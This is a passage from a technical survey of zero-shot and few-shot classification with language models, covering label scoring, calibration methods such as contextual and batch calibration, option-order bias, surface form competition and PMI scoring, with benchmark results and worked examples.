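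In other tests, GPT-2 wrote its answers. It produced rough summaries when "TL;DR:" followed an article, and its score fell by 6.4 points when this hint was removed, so a few characters in the prompt can set the task. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, only 4.1% of its answers were exactly right. Radford and colleagues still call the probabilities of these answers well calibrated, and note that GPT-2 got 63.1% right among the 1% of answers it was most confident in. The 30 most confident answers, which they list, have an average probability of 59%, and 22 of them (73%) are correct. Thirty answers are too few to tell whether the gap between 59% and 73% is real.

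In a third test, LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, and most of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. Restricting the candidates by filtering out common function words raised accuracy to 63.2% without changing the model or its logits.

### Writing a label or comparing label scores

Puri and Catanzaro (2019), in *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models*, had the model write out its label. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 to take a web page and a list of 2 to 15 titles, and write out the title under which a Reddit user had posted the page. For the tests, they replaced the titles with class names, such as "Business" and "Sports". The model had therefore been trained to choose from a list, but not on labelled examples from the six test datasets.

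Their larger model, with 355 million parameters, averaged 62.9% across the six, compared with 33.1% for random guessing and 91.9% for a model of the same size trained on each dataset's labels. The largest gain over guessing was 45 points (52.5% against 7.3%), on DBPedia, which has 14 classes of encyclopedia entry. That score came from a version trained on a quarter of the Reddit data. The version trained on all of it did better on average but scored 44.8% on DBPedia.

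A model that writes out its answer may produce something that is not a label. Puri and Catanzaro's model sometimes merged "Education & Reference" and "Science & Mathematics" into "Education & Mathematics". With well-chosen class names, fewer than 1% of answers were invalid. But when the researchers shortened "Positive Sentiment" and "Negative Sentiment" to "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, 44.3% of answers were invalid, and accuracy fell from 63.2% to 35.9%. About 64% of the valid answers were still correct, so accuracy seems to have fallen because of the invalid answers, not because the model judged the reviews less well.

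Comparing label scores rules out invalid answers, and might have given usable answers in many of these cases. However, a researcher who sees 44% invalid answers knows that something is wrong with the prompt. Without invalid answers as a warning, the researcher has to check the label mass to find out.

### Cloze patterns and GPT-3

Schick and Schütze compared label scores instead, using RoBERTa-large, a masked model related to BERT. They tried several patterns for each of four English datasets: restaurant reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG's News), question topics (Yahoo) and sentence pairs (MNLI), where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither.

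| Method | Yelp (5 classes) | AG's News (4) | Yahoo (10) | MNLI (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, average over patterns | 33.8% | 69.5% | 44.0% | 39.1% |
| Zero-shot, best pattern | 40.8% | 79.4% | 56.4% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, 10 examples | 21.1% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 34.2% |
| PET, 10 examples | 52.9% | 87.5% | 63.8% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, 1,000 examples | 63.0% | 86.9% | 70.5% | 73.1% |

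Without any labelled examples, the average pattern beat guessing on all four datasets, though only by about 6 points on MNLI. The best pattern beat the average by up to 12 points, but identifying it requires labelled examples. An ordinary classifier trained on ten examples learned almost nothing.

Their own method, pattern-exploiting training or PET, combines the two approaches. It trains one copy of the model per pattern on the few available examples, uses the copies' averaged label scores to label a large collection of unlabelled texts, and then trains an ordinary classifier on that collection. A repeated version of the procedure, which needs no human labels, reached 87.5% on AG's News, slightly better than the classifier trained on 1,000 examples. So the zero-shot scores contained much more information about the topic than a single pattern's accuracy suggests, although extracting it took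 many unlabelled texts.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. The researchers put examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared candidate answers. Biderman and colleagues report that this comparison used the sum of each answer's token log-probabilities for some tasks and the average per token for others.

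On three sets of exam questions, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared each answer's probability after the question with its probability without the question. EleutherAI, which maintains a widely used evaluation program, points out that the only stated reason for using this rule on these three sets was that it improved the results. Picking a scoring rule this way requires knowing the right answers to some questions, so the resulting accuracy isn't strictly zero-shot. Later researchers justified the rule on the grounds that different wordings of an answer compete for probability. They also found that GPT-3 favours some labels whatever the text.

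### Why predicting the next word helps

Saunshi and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why training on next words should help a model classify texts, which these experiments don't explain. They consider classifiers that give every word in the vocabulary a weight, multiply each weight by the probability of that word coming next, and add up the results. The sign of the total determines the class. Comparing two label words is the simplest case, with a weight of +1 for one word, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest.

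Their main assumption is that the task is "natural". This means that some set of weights, none larger than B in size, would classify the texts with a loss of at most τ if we knew the true probabilities of the next words. If so, a real model's probabilities support a classifier with

loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the gap between the model's cross-entropy and its lowest possible value, and γ is roughly the share of the training text that resembles the task. If a tenth of that text consists of similar reviews, γ is about 0.1.

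The proof has three steps. First, a small gap in cross-entropy means that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones on average. Second, the bound on the weights limits how much weighted sums of the two sets of probabilities can then differ. Third, dividing by γ allows for the worst case, in which all the model's errors are on the texts we want to classify. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the proof also covers hand-picked label words, as long as they would work with the true probabilities.

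The bound explains why prompts help. One of the losses that the theorem covers, the hinge loss, is zero only when the weighted total is at least 1 on the correct side. If the label words together have a true probability of 0.16, the weights must reach at least 1/0.16, or 6.25. With γ at 0.1, the square-root term then stays below 1, which is the loss of a classifier that always outputs zero, only if ε is below about 0.0013. A prompt that raises the label mass to 0.8 allows weights of 1.25 and raises the limit on ε to 0.032, 25 times as high. These requirements are strict, and nobody can check whether a model meets them because the lowest possible cross-entropy for real text is unknown. The theorem therefore shows which conditions favour zero-shot classification but can't be used to predict its accuracy.

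Saunshi and colleagues tested the assumption with a small GPT-2 on film reviews. A classifier that used the probabilities of one or two words per class got 78.7% right. It reached 82.6% with about 30 relevant words and 87.5% with the full hidden vector. These aren't zero-shot results, because the weights were fitted to thousands of labelled reviews. They show that a few words capture most of the relevant information, but not all. The theory doesn't fully explain the hidden vector's advantage.

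### Zero-shot classification in 2026

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small models with up to 9 billion parameters. Intent classification means working out what a user wants, for example mapping "Set an alarm for 7am" to the label for setting alarms. The prompt listed every allowed label, up to 150, and asked for the label alone. The models wrote their answers freely, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label after minor clean-up.

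The best model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged 66.0% over eight datasets. Training to follow instructions improved the average by 1 to 10 points in all six pairs of models that allowed a clean comparison. One small reasoning model scored zero on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests with 60 labels, because its reasoning used up the 20-token limit before it reached an answer. Ganesh and colleagues counted all invalid answers as wrong and don't report how many there were, so for the weaker models we can't separate poor classification from poor formatting. Some labels were also easy to confuse. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error on MASSIVE was answering "music query" when the right label was "play music".

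They also measured calibration on MASSIVE, using the probability of the whole written answer as the model's confidence. Longer labels tend to get lower confidence under this measure, as with the plain sum above. The most accurate model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was right 71.8% of the time but had an expected calibration error of 0.335. The model with the lowest calibration error, 0.032, was right only 3% of the time.

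Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, examined confidence scores as a way to let a program decide the clear cases and send the rest to a person. They used three two-class datasets. For the token-probability score, they took the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the answer and rescaled them into a probability s for one class. The confidence is the larger of s and 1 − s, and the program decides a case if its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

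Depending on the model and dataset, 65% to 94% of cases had a confidence above 0.99, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold. Suppose the log-odds between "Yes" and "No" are 10 in one case and 12 in another. The confidences are 0.99995 and 0.99999, which both round to 1.0000 at four decimals, so a program using the rounded values has to accept both cases or neither. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 4 gives confidences of 0.92 and 0.95, which are easy to separate.

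Sun and colleagues fitted temperatures between 1.9 and 6.8, which means the raw scores were overconfident. They then searched a fixed list of thresholds, about 0.005 apart, for the one that let the program decide the most cases with at most 5% errors. For GPT-4o-mini, the program could decide at most 5% of the cases with the raw scores, and 63% to 75% after temperature scaling. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so it helped only because the raw scores had been rounded and the list of thresholds was coarse. With full-precision raw scores and any threshold allowed, the program would have done just as well without scaling.

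The researchers could test this on only two of their nine models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, because log-probabilities were not available to them for the other seven. One of the seven, Llama-3.1-8B, has public weights, so anyone who runs it on their own computer can read its logits. For closed models, people usually ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers instead. In this study, stated confidences ranked the cases well but took only 1 to 13 distinct values above 0.5, with a median of six. Asking for three decimals made the ranking worse in all six combinations of model and dataset the researchers tried.

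## Contextual calibration: correcting a preference for certain labels

Comparing label words always produces an answer, even if the model would favour the same word after almost any text. Researchers call this preference label bias. It is easiest to see in few-shot prompts, which show the model a few labelled examples before the text it has to classify. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured label bias in GPT-3 and proposed a correction that needs no further labelled data.

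In one test, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters classified film reviews from the SST-2 dataset after seeing four labelled examples. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4% across all possible orders of the same four examples. With two examples in the prompt, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Adding examples didn't always help, and on DBPedia accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

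### Three sources of label bias

GPT-3 tends to repeat the labels that appear most often in the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. This explains the drop on DBPedia, where the model often repeated the class of the prompt's single example. GPT-3 also favours labels near the end of the prompt, and this recency bias can outweigh majority label bias. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. Both biases also affect answers to factual questions. With four solved LAMA questions in the prompt, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although one of those four was correct only 24.7% of the time.

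The third source, common token bias, makes the model favour words that are frequent in its training text, regardless of the examples in the prompt. DBPedia's 14 classes are equally common, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases typically shift all the probabilities in one direction. With one of their prompts, the model gave most reviews a high probability of "Positive", so the usual cut-off of 0.5 labelled many negative reviews as positive. A cut-off of 0.68 would have classified 94% of reviews correctly, which means the probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones well. Finding that cut-off directly requires labelled reviews, but contextual calibration estimates it without them.

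### The correction step by step

The researcher keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the text to be classified with a content-free input. Zhao and colleagues used "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. They computed the restricted distribution over the label words for each input and averaged the results. For a real text, they then divided each label's probability by its content-free average and chose the label with the largest quotient. Rescaling the quotients to sum to one gives a corrected distribution.

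| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free average | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real review ÷ average | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled | 0.39 | 0.61 |

In this invented example, the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.60 with the review and 0.70 without it. The review lowered the probability of "Positive", so the corrected answer is "Negative".

Dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms. The review's log-probabilities are −0.51 for "Positive" and −0.92 for "Negative", and those of the content-free average are −0.36 and −1.20. Subtracting the second pair from the first leaves −0.15 for "Positive" and 0.29 for "Negative", so the log-odds of "Positive" fall from 0.41 to −0.44. The correction subtracts the same constants for every text, so with two labels it is equivalent to raising the probability cut-off for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.70.

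The table below gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) before and after the correction. The four-example figures are averages over five random sets of examples.

| Task | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News (4 topics) | 43.9% → 73.9% | 61.0% → 85.9% |
| TREC (6 question types) | 47.4% → 57.4% | 60.2% → 69.7% |
| DBPedia (14 classes) | 22.0% → 59.7% | 84.6% → 86.9% |
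| SST-2 (2 classes) | 71.6% → 75.8% | 93.6% → 94.3% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 57.8% → 57.8% | 58.7% → 60.4% |
| LAMA (facts) | 23.5% → 30.1% | 62.0% → 61.8% |

The correction helped most where the uncorrected model did badly, and it made results depend less on the choice of examples. On AG's News with four examples, the standard deviation across the five sets of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. With no examples, the corrected 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 63.2% on the same task, 19.3 points more than the uncorrected 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model's uncorrected score may therefore have been a poor measure of what it could do.

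### When an empty input favours a label

The division makes sense only if a content-free input should get the same probability for every label. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LAMPO* that this assumption fails for labels such as "neutral" and "non-hate", which are sensible answers when there is no text. Suppose a model responds to "N/A" with 0.8 for "neutral" and 0.1 each for "positive" and "negative", and to a factual tweet with 0.7 for "neutral", 0.2 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". The correction changes the tweet's probabilities to 0.23, 0.52 and 0.26, so the tweet is wrongly labelled positive.

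Qin and colleagues tested this with Google's Flan-T5-XXL and five examples per class. The uncorrected model wrote out its answers while the corrected one compared label scores, so the correction wasn't the only difference between them. On tweets with a "neutral" class, accuracy was 59.0% without the correction and 50.5% with it. On hate speech, the macro-F1 score, an equally weighted average of a measure of accuracy for each class, was 54.5 without it and 30.7 with it. On film reviews with five grades, including "neutral", accuracy was 20 points higher with the correction, which Qin and colleagues attribute to avoiding badly written answers.

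*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a different failure in tasks that compare two texts. In QNLI, the model has to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both are "N/A", the model leans towards "entailment" (yes), probably because the two texts are identical. The correction then lowers the probability of "entailment" for every pair, as if the model generally preferred that label, although real questions and answers rarely match word for word. With one example per class, the correction reduced the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%.

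Even for single texts, "N/A" is not quite neutral. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that correcting the model GPT-J with "N/A" biased it towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. Correcting it with random English words didn't have this effect.

### Random words and real texts

Other methods subtract a different quantity. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that, with two labels, each method predicts "positive" when the log-odds exceed a reference point, and the methods differ in how they choose that point.

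Fei and colleagues introduced domain-context calibration because a task's subject matter can also bias a model towards a label. Medical notes mostly concern people with health problems, so ordinary medical words may make "sick" more probable than "healthy" whatever the note says. Given random English words, GPT-J favoured neither "neutral" nor "hate". Given random words from a hate speech detection dataset of tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the dataset had nearly equal numbers of the two classes.

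Domain-context calibration draws random words from the task's unlabelled texts to make a jumble as long as an average text. It does this 20 times, averages the model's label probabilities for the jumbles, and divides the label probabilities for the real text by those averages. On three tweet datasets whose typical words strongly biased the model towards certain labels, GPT-3 with eight examples had an average macro-F1 of 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration. Without domain-context calibration, larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones on such tasks.

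The method assumes that random words from the task's texts should favour no class. This is plausible when the classes are about equally common. If nine in ten tweets were hateful, most of the random words would come from hateful tweets, and the correction would treat some real evidence as bias and remove it.

Zhou and colleagues' batch calibration instead averages the label probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled test inputs and divides each input's probabilities by that average. About ten inputs were enough for good results. The table shows accuracy for PaLM 2-S with one example per class. In the CB task, the model decides whether a text implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither.

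| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| CB | 45.7% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |

Batch calibration depends more directly on class frequencies. For example, if 10% of messages are spam, a spam filter with accurate probabilities gives an average spam probability of 0.10. Batch calibration treats this correct average as bias. It raises the probability for a message with a 0.30 chance of being spam to 0.79, so the filter blocks a message that is probably genuine.

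*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weakened form of batch calibration and warns that it lowers accuracy when class frequencies are extreme. The method raised accuracy slightly on two tasks with 20 options each, but on a separate test of 46,320 decisions it lowered one Qwen model's accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% and another's from 67.6% to 65.6%.

None of these methods fully solves the problem of scoring labels that are several tokens long. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with Llama 3.1 8B, domain-context and batch calibration generally beat contextual calibration on datasets where label length had little effect, but performed poorly on datasets where it had a strong effect.

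### RBCorr: an average over balanced examples

One way to keep class frequencies out of the average is to choose the inputs by their labels. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, take about 100 labelled questions in which each answer is correct equally often. They average each answer's log-probability over these questions and subtract the averages from the log-probabilities for new questions. They tested this response-bias correction on 12 models and compared it with the older methods on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. These are the accuracies for the base model with two examples in the prompt:

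| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (yes/no) | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| bAbI, reading comprehension (yes/no) | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs (3 labels) | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics (A–D) | 52.1% | 41.6% | 52.4% | 52.3% |

RBCorr and batch calibration did about equally well. We would expect this because every test set was balanced, so batch calibration's assumption held without any labels. The study therefore doesn't show how much labels would help when some classes are rare.

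On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, contextual calibration made the bias worse. Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias as the share of answers that would have to change for the model to choose every label equally often. On the science and mathematics questions, contextual calibration raised this share from about 15% to 52%.

RBCorr helped the post-trained version of the model less, changing its accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.8 points, depending on the task. Corrections rarely carried over to new settings. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets met this standard, and 10% of those between models or between prompts. Label bias therefore has to be measured again whenever the prompt changes.

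### Option letters and option order

In a multiple-choice question, any answer can go under any letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used this to measure bias toward particular letters in 20 models. LLaMA-30B got 53.1% of MMLU questions right with the answers in their original order, 68.2% with every correct answer moved to A, and 41.2% with every correct answer moved to D.

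Such a model might favour the letter A or whatever option comes first. To separate these preferences, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0 points, so the letters seemed to be the main cause of its bias. For LLaMA-30B, a clear bias remained. On legal questions, however, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letter. Claude Sonnet had the strongest preference for particular positions there, and GPT-5.6 had almost none.

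Zheng and colleagues estimate a model's preference for each option letter by reordering the options of a few questions. Their correction, PriDe, then divides that preference out of the model's probabilities on the remaining questions. They describe the result as the model's "true belief" about the options, which assumes that the preference for a letter and the preference for an answer are separate factors that multiply.

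We can test that assumption by asking each question once per rotation of its options, so that every answer appears once in every position. Suppose an answer's logit is c + b, where c depends only on the answer and b only on its position. If we average each answer's log-probabilities over all rotations, every average includes each position's b exactly once. The position terms then cancel when we compare answers, so reversing the list of options should not change the comparison.

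Zhang and colleagues applied this to 11 models and the task of sorting bank customers' requests into 20 categories. Reversing the list changed 33% of the answers before averaging and 14% after averaging over all 20 rotations, so the two preferences are not fully separable. Averaging raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.7%, but it needs 20 runs per question.

Dividing out a letter preference stabilises answers less than its effect on bias scores suggests. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and split a common bias score into two parts: the share of questions whose answer changes when the options are reordered, and how unevenly those changing answers fall across the letters. Corrections like PriDe mainly reduced the unevenness and hardly changed the number of unstable questions. Combining each ordering with its reverse made about a third of the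 unstable questions stable, though some settled on the same wrong answer both times.

Newer models are still sensitive to order. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten large models to grade film reviews from 1 to 5, then reversed the meaning of the numbers. The reversal changed between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of the grades. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed grades by 3.3 points.

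### Why removing label bias does not make confidence match accuracy

Zhao and colleagues took the word "calibration" from measuring instruments, such as a scale that must read zero when empty. They note that this differs from matching confidence to accuracy. A scale that reads zero when empty can still show three kilograms for every kilogram placed on it.

Suppose a model's log-odds are three times as large as they should be, plus a constant 1 in favour of "positive". For a group of reviews of which 70% are positive, the correct log-odds are 0.85, but the model's are 3.54, a probability of 0.97. Subtracting the constant removes the label bias, but the model is still far too confident, with log-odds of 2.54, a probability of 0.93. Correcting this requires dividing by 3, a number that can't be estimated from empty or unlabelled inputs because it depends on how often the answers are right.

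Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account. On the bank requests, averaging over rotations and dividing out the label preference reduced the average expected calibration error only from 0.251 to 0.223. On a second task, sorting newsgroup posts by topic, the error rose from 0.276 to 0.285. Adding a temperature fitted to labelled examples brought the two errors down to 0.088 and 0.099. But on another benchmark, adding the temperature raised the error of IBM's Granite from 0.270 to 0.301, though the difference was within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single temperature can't help a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

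## Surface form competition and scoring the text given its label

A label can score lower than another label even if the model has no bias against it, because the model may have put probability on a different way of writing the same answer. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same idea, but a language model scores them as different strings, so any probability it gives to one is unavailable to the other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. A surface form is the particular string of characters that expresses an idea.

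The main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the options include "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". A person would pick the bath. A language model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, and "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so "puddle" can get a higher probability. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but it ranks "Canada" first when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

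### Dividing by an answer's usual probability

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short phrase that only sets up the task:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | task phrase)

For CommonsenseQA the phrase is "the answer is:", and for questions about causes it is "because". The logarithm of the ratio, called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI here), measures how much more probable the question makes the answer. The researchers first tried using each answer's probability without any context, but these estimates varied wildly because models are not trained to predict isolated fragments. Contextual calibration does nearly the same division with content-free inputs, but for a fixed set of labels, while PMI also works when every question has its own options.

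Suppose the question is what office workers use to send e-mails, and the options are "PC" and "telephone". These are invented probabilities:

| Continuation | After the question | After "the answer is:" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer (not an option) | 0.50 | 0.010 | 50 |
| PC | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 |
| telephone | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 |

"Telephone" wins by plain probability, although the model gives computers a total probability of 0.55 under the names "computer" and "PC". The ratio makes "PC" the winner, with the same score as "computer". This works because "PC" receives one eleventh of the probability for computers in both columns, so that fraction cancels in the ratio.

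However, the ratio also divides by how common the idea is. If "telephone" had a probability of 0.001 after the task phrase, its ratio would be 100 and it would rank first, even though the model gives computers a probability of 0.55 after the question and "telephone" only 0.10. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer would avoid this, but it requires a complete list of wordings. The ratios can also exceed one, so they are not probabilities, and we can't infer from a ratio of 50 how often such answers are right.

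The table shows accuracy without training examples, first with plain probability and then with the PMI score. The last column gives the largest model's accuracy when the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens.

| Task | GPT-2 (1.6B) | GPT-3 (2.7B) | GPT-3 (175B) | 175B, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 22.4% → 46.0% | 17.2% → 42.8% | 33.2% → 58.0% | 43.8% |
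| CommonsenseQA | 38.6% → 47.8% | 33.2% → 44.7% | 61.0% → 66.7% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 25.2% → 33.8% | 21.6% → 30.5% | 40.2% → 45.5% | 43.2% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 56.2% → 49.9% | 50.4% → 44.7% | 73.5% → 63.3% | 67.0% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 69.0% → 71.6% | 68.4% → 74.4% | 85.2% → 89.2% | 82.8% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 38.4% → 37.8% | 34.5% → 34.2% | 57.6% → 53.5% | 77.2% |
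| TREC (question types) | 22.8% → 32.8% | 29.4% → 57.2% | 47.2% → 58.4% | 25.4% |
| AG's News (topics) | 64.8% → 65.4% | 69.0% → 67.9% | 75.4% → 74.7% | 75.4% |

The PMI score was best or tied for best on 12 of the 16 test sets with the 2.7-billion-parameter model and on 11 with the largest model. With the largest model, it also beat the published results of contextual calibration on four of five tasks. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the prompts also differed. On AG's News, uncorrected GPT-3 scored 43.9% with Zhao and colleagues' prompt and 75.4% with the prompt used to test the PMI score.

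Dividing by an answer's general probability does worse on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag because that probability helps to identify the right answer. Many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, such as a sentence about ocean water evaporating and condensing. In HellaSwag, a machine wrote the wrong endings, and many are odd even without the context.

### Testing the explanation by reversing sentences

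To check whether competing wordings were the cause, Holtzman and colleagues rearranged the COPA questions. One question begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the first option more probability, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. The researchers moved each option to the front and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored words are then the same for both options, so wordings no longer compete, and GPT-3 gives "the bar closed" more probability after the 3 AM option.

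The reversed score is also less sensitive to phrasing. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowers the option's log-probability from about −16 to about −20, which makes it roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed order, the score stays at about −12.

The results for the whole dataset are less clear. If competition lowers the accuracy of plain probability, reversing the sentences should raise it. This happened for only four of eight models, while three did worse. The largest GPT-3 model got 85.2% right in the original order, 83.6% in the reversed order and 89.2% with the PMI score. Holtzman and colleagues still conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does worse, and suggest that the reversed sentences read less naturally. If so, the test can't show how much of the PMI score's advantage comes from removing competition.

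### When competition cannot change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, gave the problem a precise definition. For each option, they take the total probability of every string with the same meaning and subtract the probability of the option as written. The sum of these differences over all the options is the competing mass:

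competing mass = Σ [P(all wordings of the option) − P(the option as written)]

Nobody can list every competing wording of an answer, but the total probability of the unlisted wordings is at most 1 minus the label mass, which is the total probability the model assigns to the listed options.

This gives a simple test. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The label mass is 0.90, which leaves 0.10. In the worst case for the leading option, all of this belongs to other wordings of "puddle". Counting them would raise "puddle" to 0.45, which is still less than 0.55. In general, competition cannot change the choice if

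1 − label mass < P(top option) − P(second option)

If the condition fails, competition may or may not have changed the answer. It clearly fails for the film review in the first section, where 0.84 of the probability goes to neither label and the two labels' probabilities differ by only 0.07.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. With only the question in the prompt, the condition never held for more than 20% of a dataset's questions. When they listed the options with letters, had the model choose a letter and added two solved examples, the condition held for more than 95% of each dataset's questions for all three post-trained models, and for 63% to 97% for the three base models.

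Raising the label mass did not reliably raise accuracy. The table gives the average label mass, then the accuracy, on CommonsenseQA with one solved example in the prompt. Guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Question only | Options listed | Options with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 2%, 57.4% | 76%, 35.4% | 97%, 18.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 5%, 63.5% | 86%, 51.3% | 98%, 48.3% |
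| FLAN-T5-XXL (post-trained) | 10%, 69.0% | 99%, 87.8% | >99%, 86.8% |
| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | 14%, 71.4% | 93%, 79.8% | >99%, 79.4% |

OPT learned from the example to answer with a letter, but not which letter to choose. The post-trained models did better when they saw the options, and FLAN-T5's training had included CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, showing a model the options without the question raised the average label mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised label mass by only about 3 more points but accuracy by about 12. A high label mass therefore mostly shows that the model has recognised the permitted answers.

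These results don't rule out competition in the question-only prompts, because adding the options changes the task as well as the label mass. For example, OPT's difficulty with letters could hide any benefit from removing competition.

The PMI score also helped in only some settings. With question-only prompts, it raised accuracy in 88 of the 90 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples. But when FLAN-T5's prompt included lettered options and no solved examples, the PMI score lowered its MMLU accuracy from 53.9% to 37.4%. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend the PMI score for base models when the prompt leaves out the options, and plain probability with lettered options for post-trained models.

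Synonyms do divide an answer's probability, which can make a correct option lose. This matters most when the label mass is low. But neither study measured how much probability the synonyms took, and the PMI score's gains could also come from removing the model's general preference for common answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that the score introduces its own form of competition. An answer that fits many questions has a high probability after the task phrase, so its score is low even when it is right.

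The wording of an answer remains a problem for current evaluations. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) trains models on equivalent knowledge in different languages or English phrasings, so any difference in their scores must come from the measurement. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, prescribes the PMI score for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA when the model scores the text of each answer. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the PMI score on the same three datasets, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) lists it as an option for testing base models. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58% to 63% of the time. The researchers had chosen the PMI score in advance, so they could not pick whichever rule gave the best result.

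### Turning the question round with Bayes' rule

The reversed COPA questions are an example of channel scoring, which compares how probable each label makes the text. To see how this relates to the PMI score, let x be the text and y a label. The probability of both together can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Dividing by P(x) P(y) gives

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

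The left side is the ratio behind the PMI score. On the right, P(x) is the same for every label, so ranking the labels by P(x | y) gives the same order. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) has an invented example that we can use to check this. After "Who barks?", a model with a three-word vocabulary gives "dog" and "puppy" 0.3 each and "cat" 0.4, so direct scoring with the options "dog" and "cat" picks "cat". Before the question, the probabilities are 0.2 each for "dog" and "puppy" and 0.6 for "cat". The probability of the question is 0.9 given "dog" or "puppy" and 0.4 given "cat", which makes P(x) 0.6. Both sides of the equation are 1.5 for "dog" (0.3/0.2 and 0.9/0.6) and 0.67 for "cat" (0.4/0.6 on each side), so both scores pick "dog".

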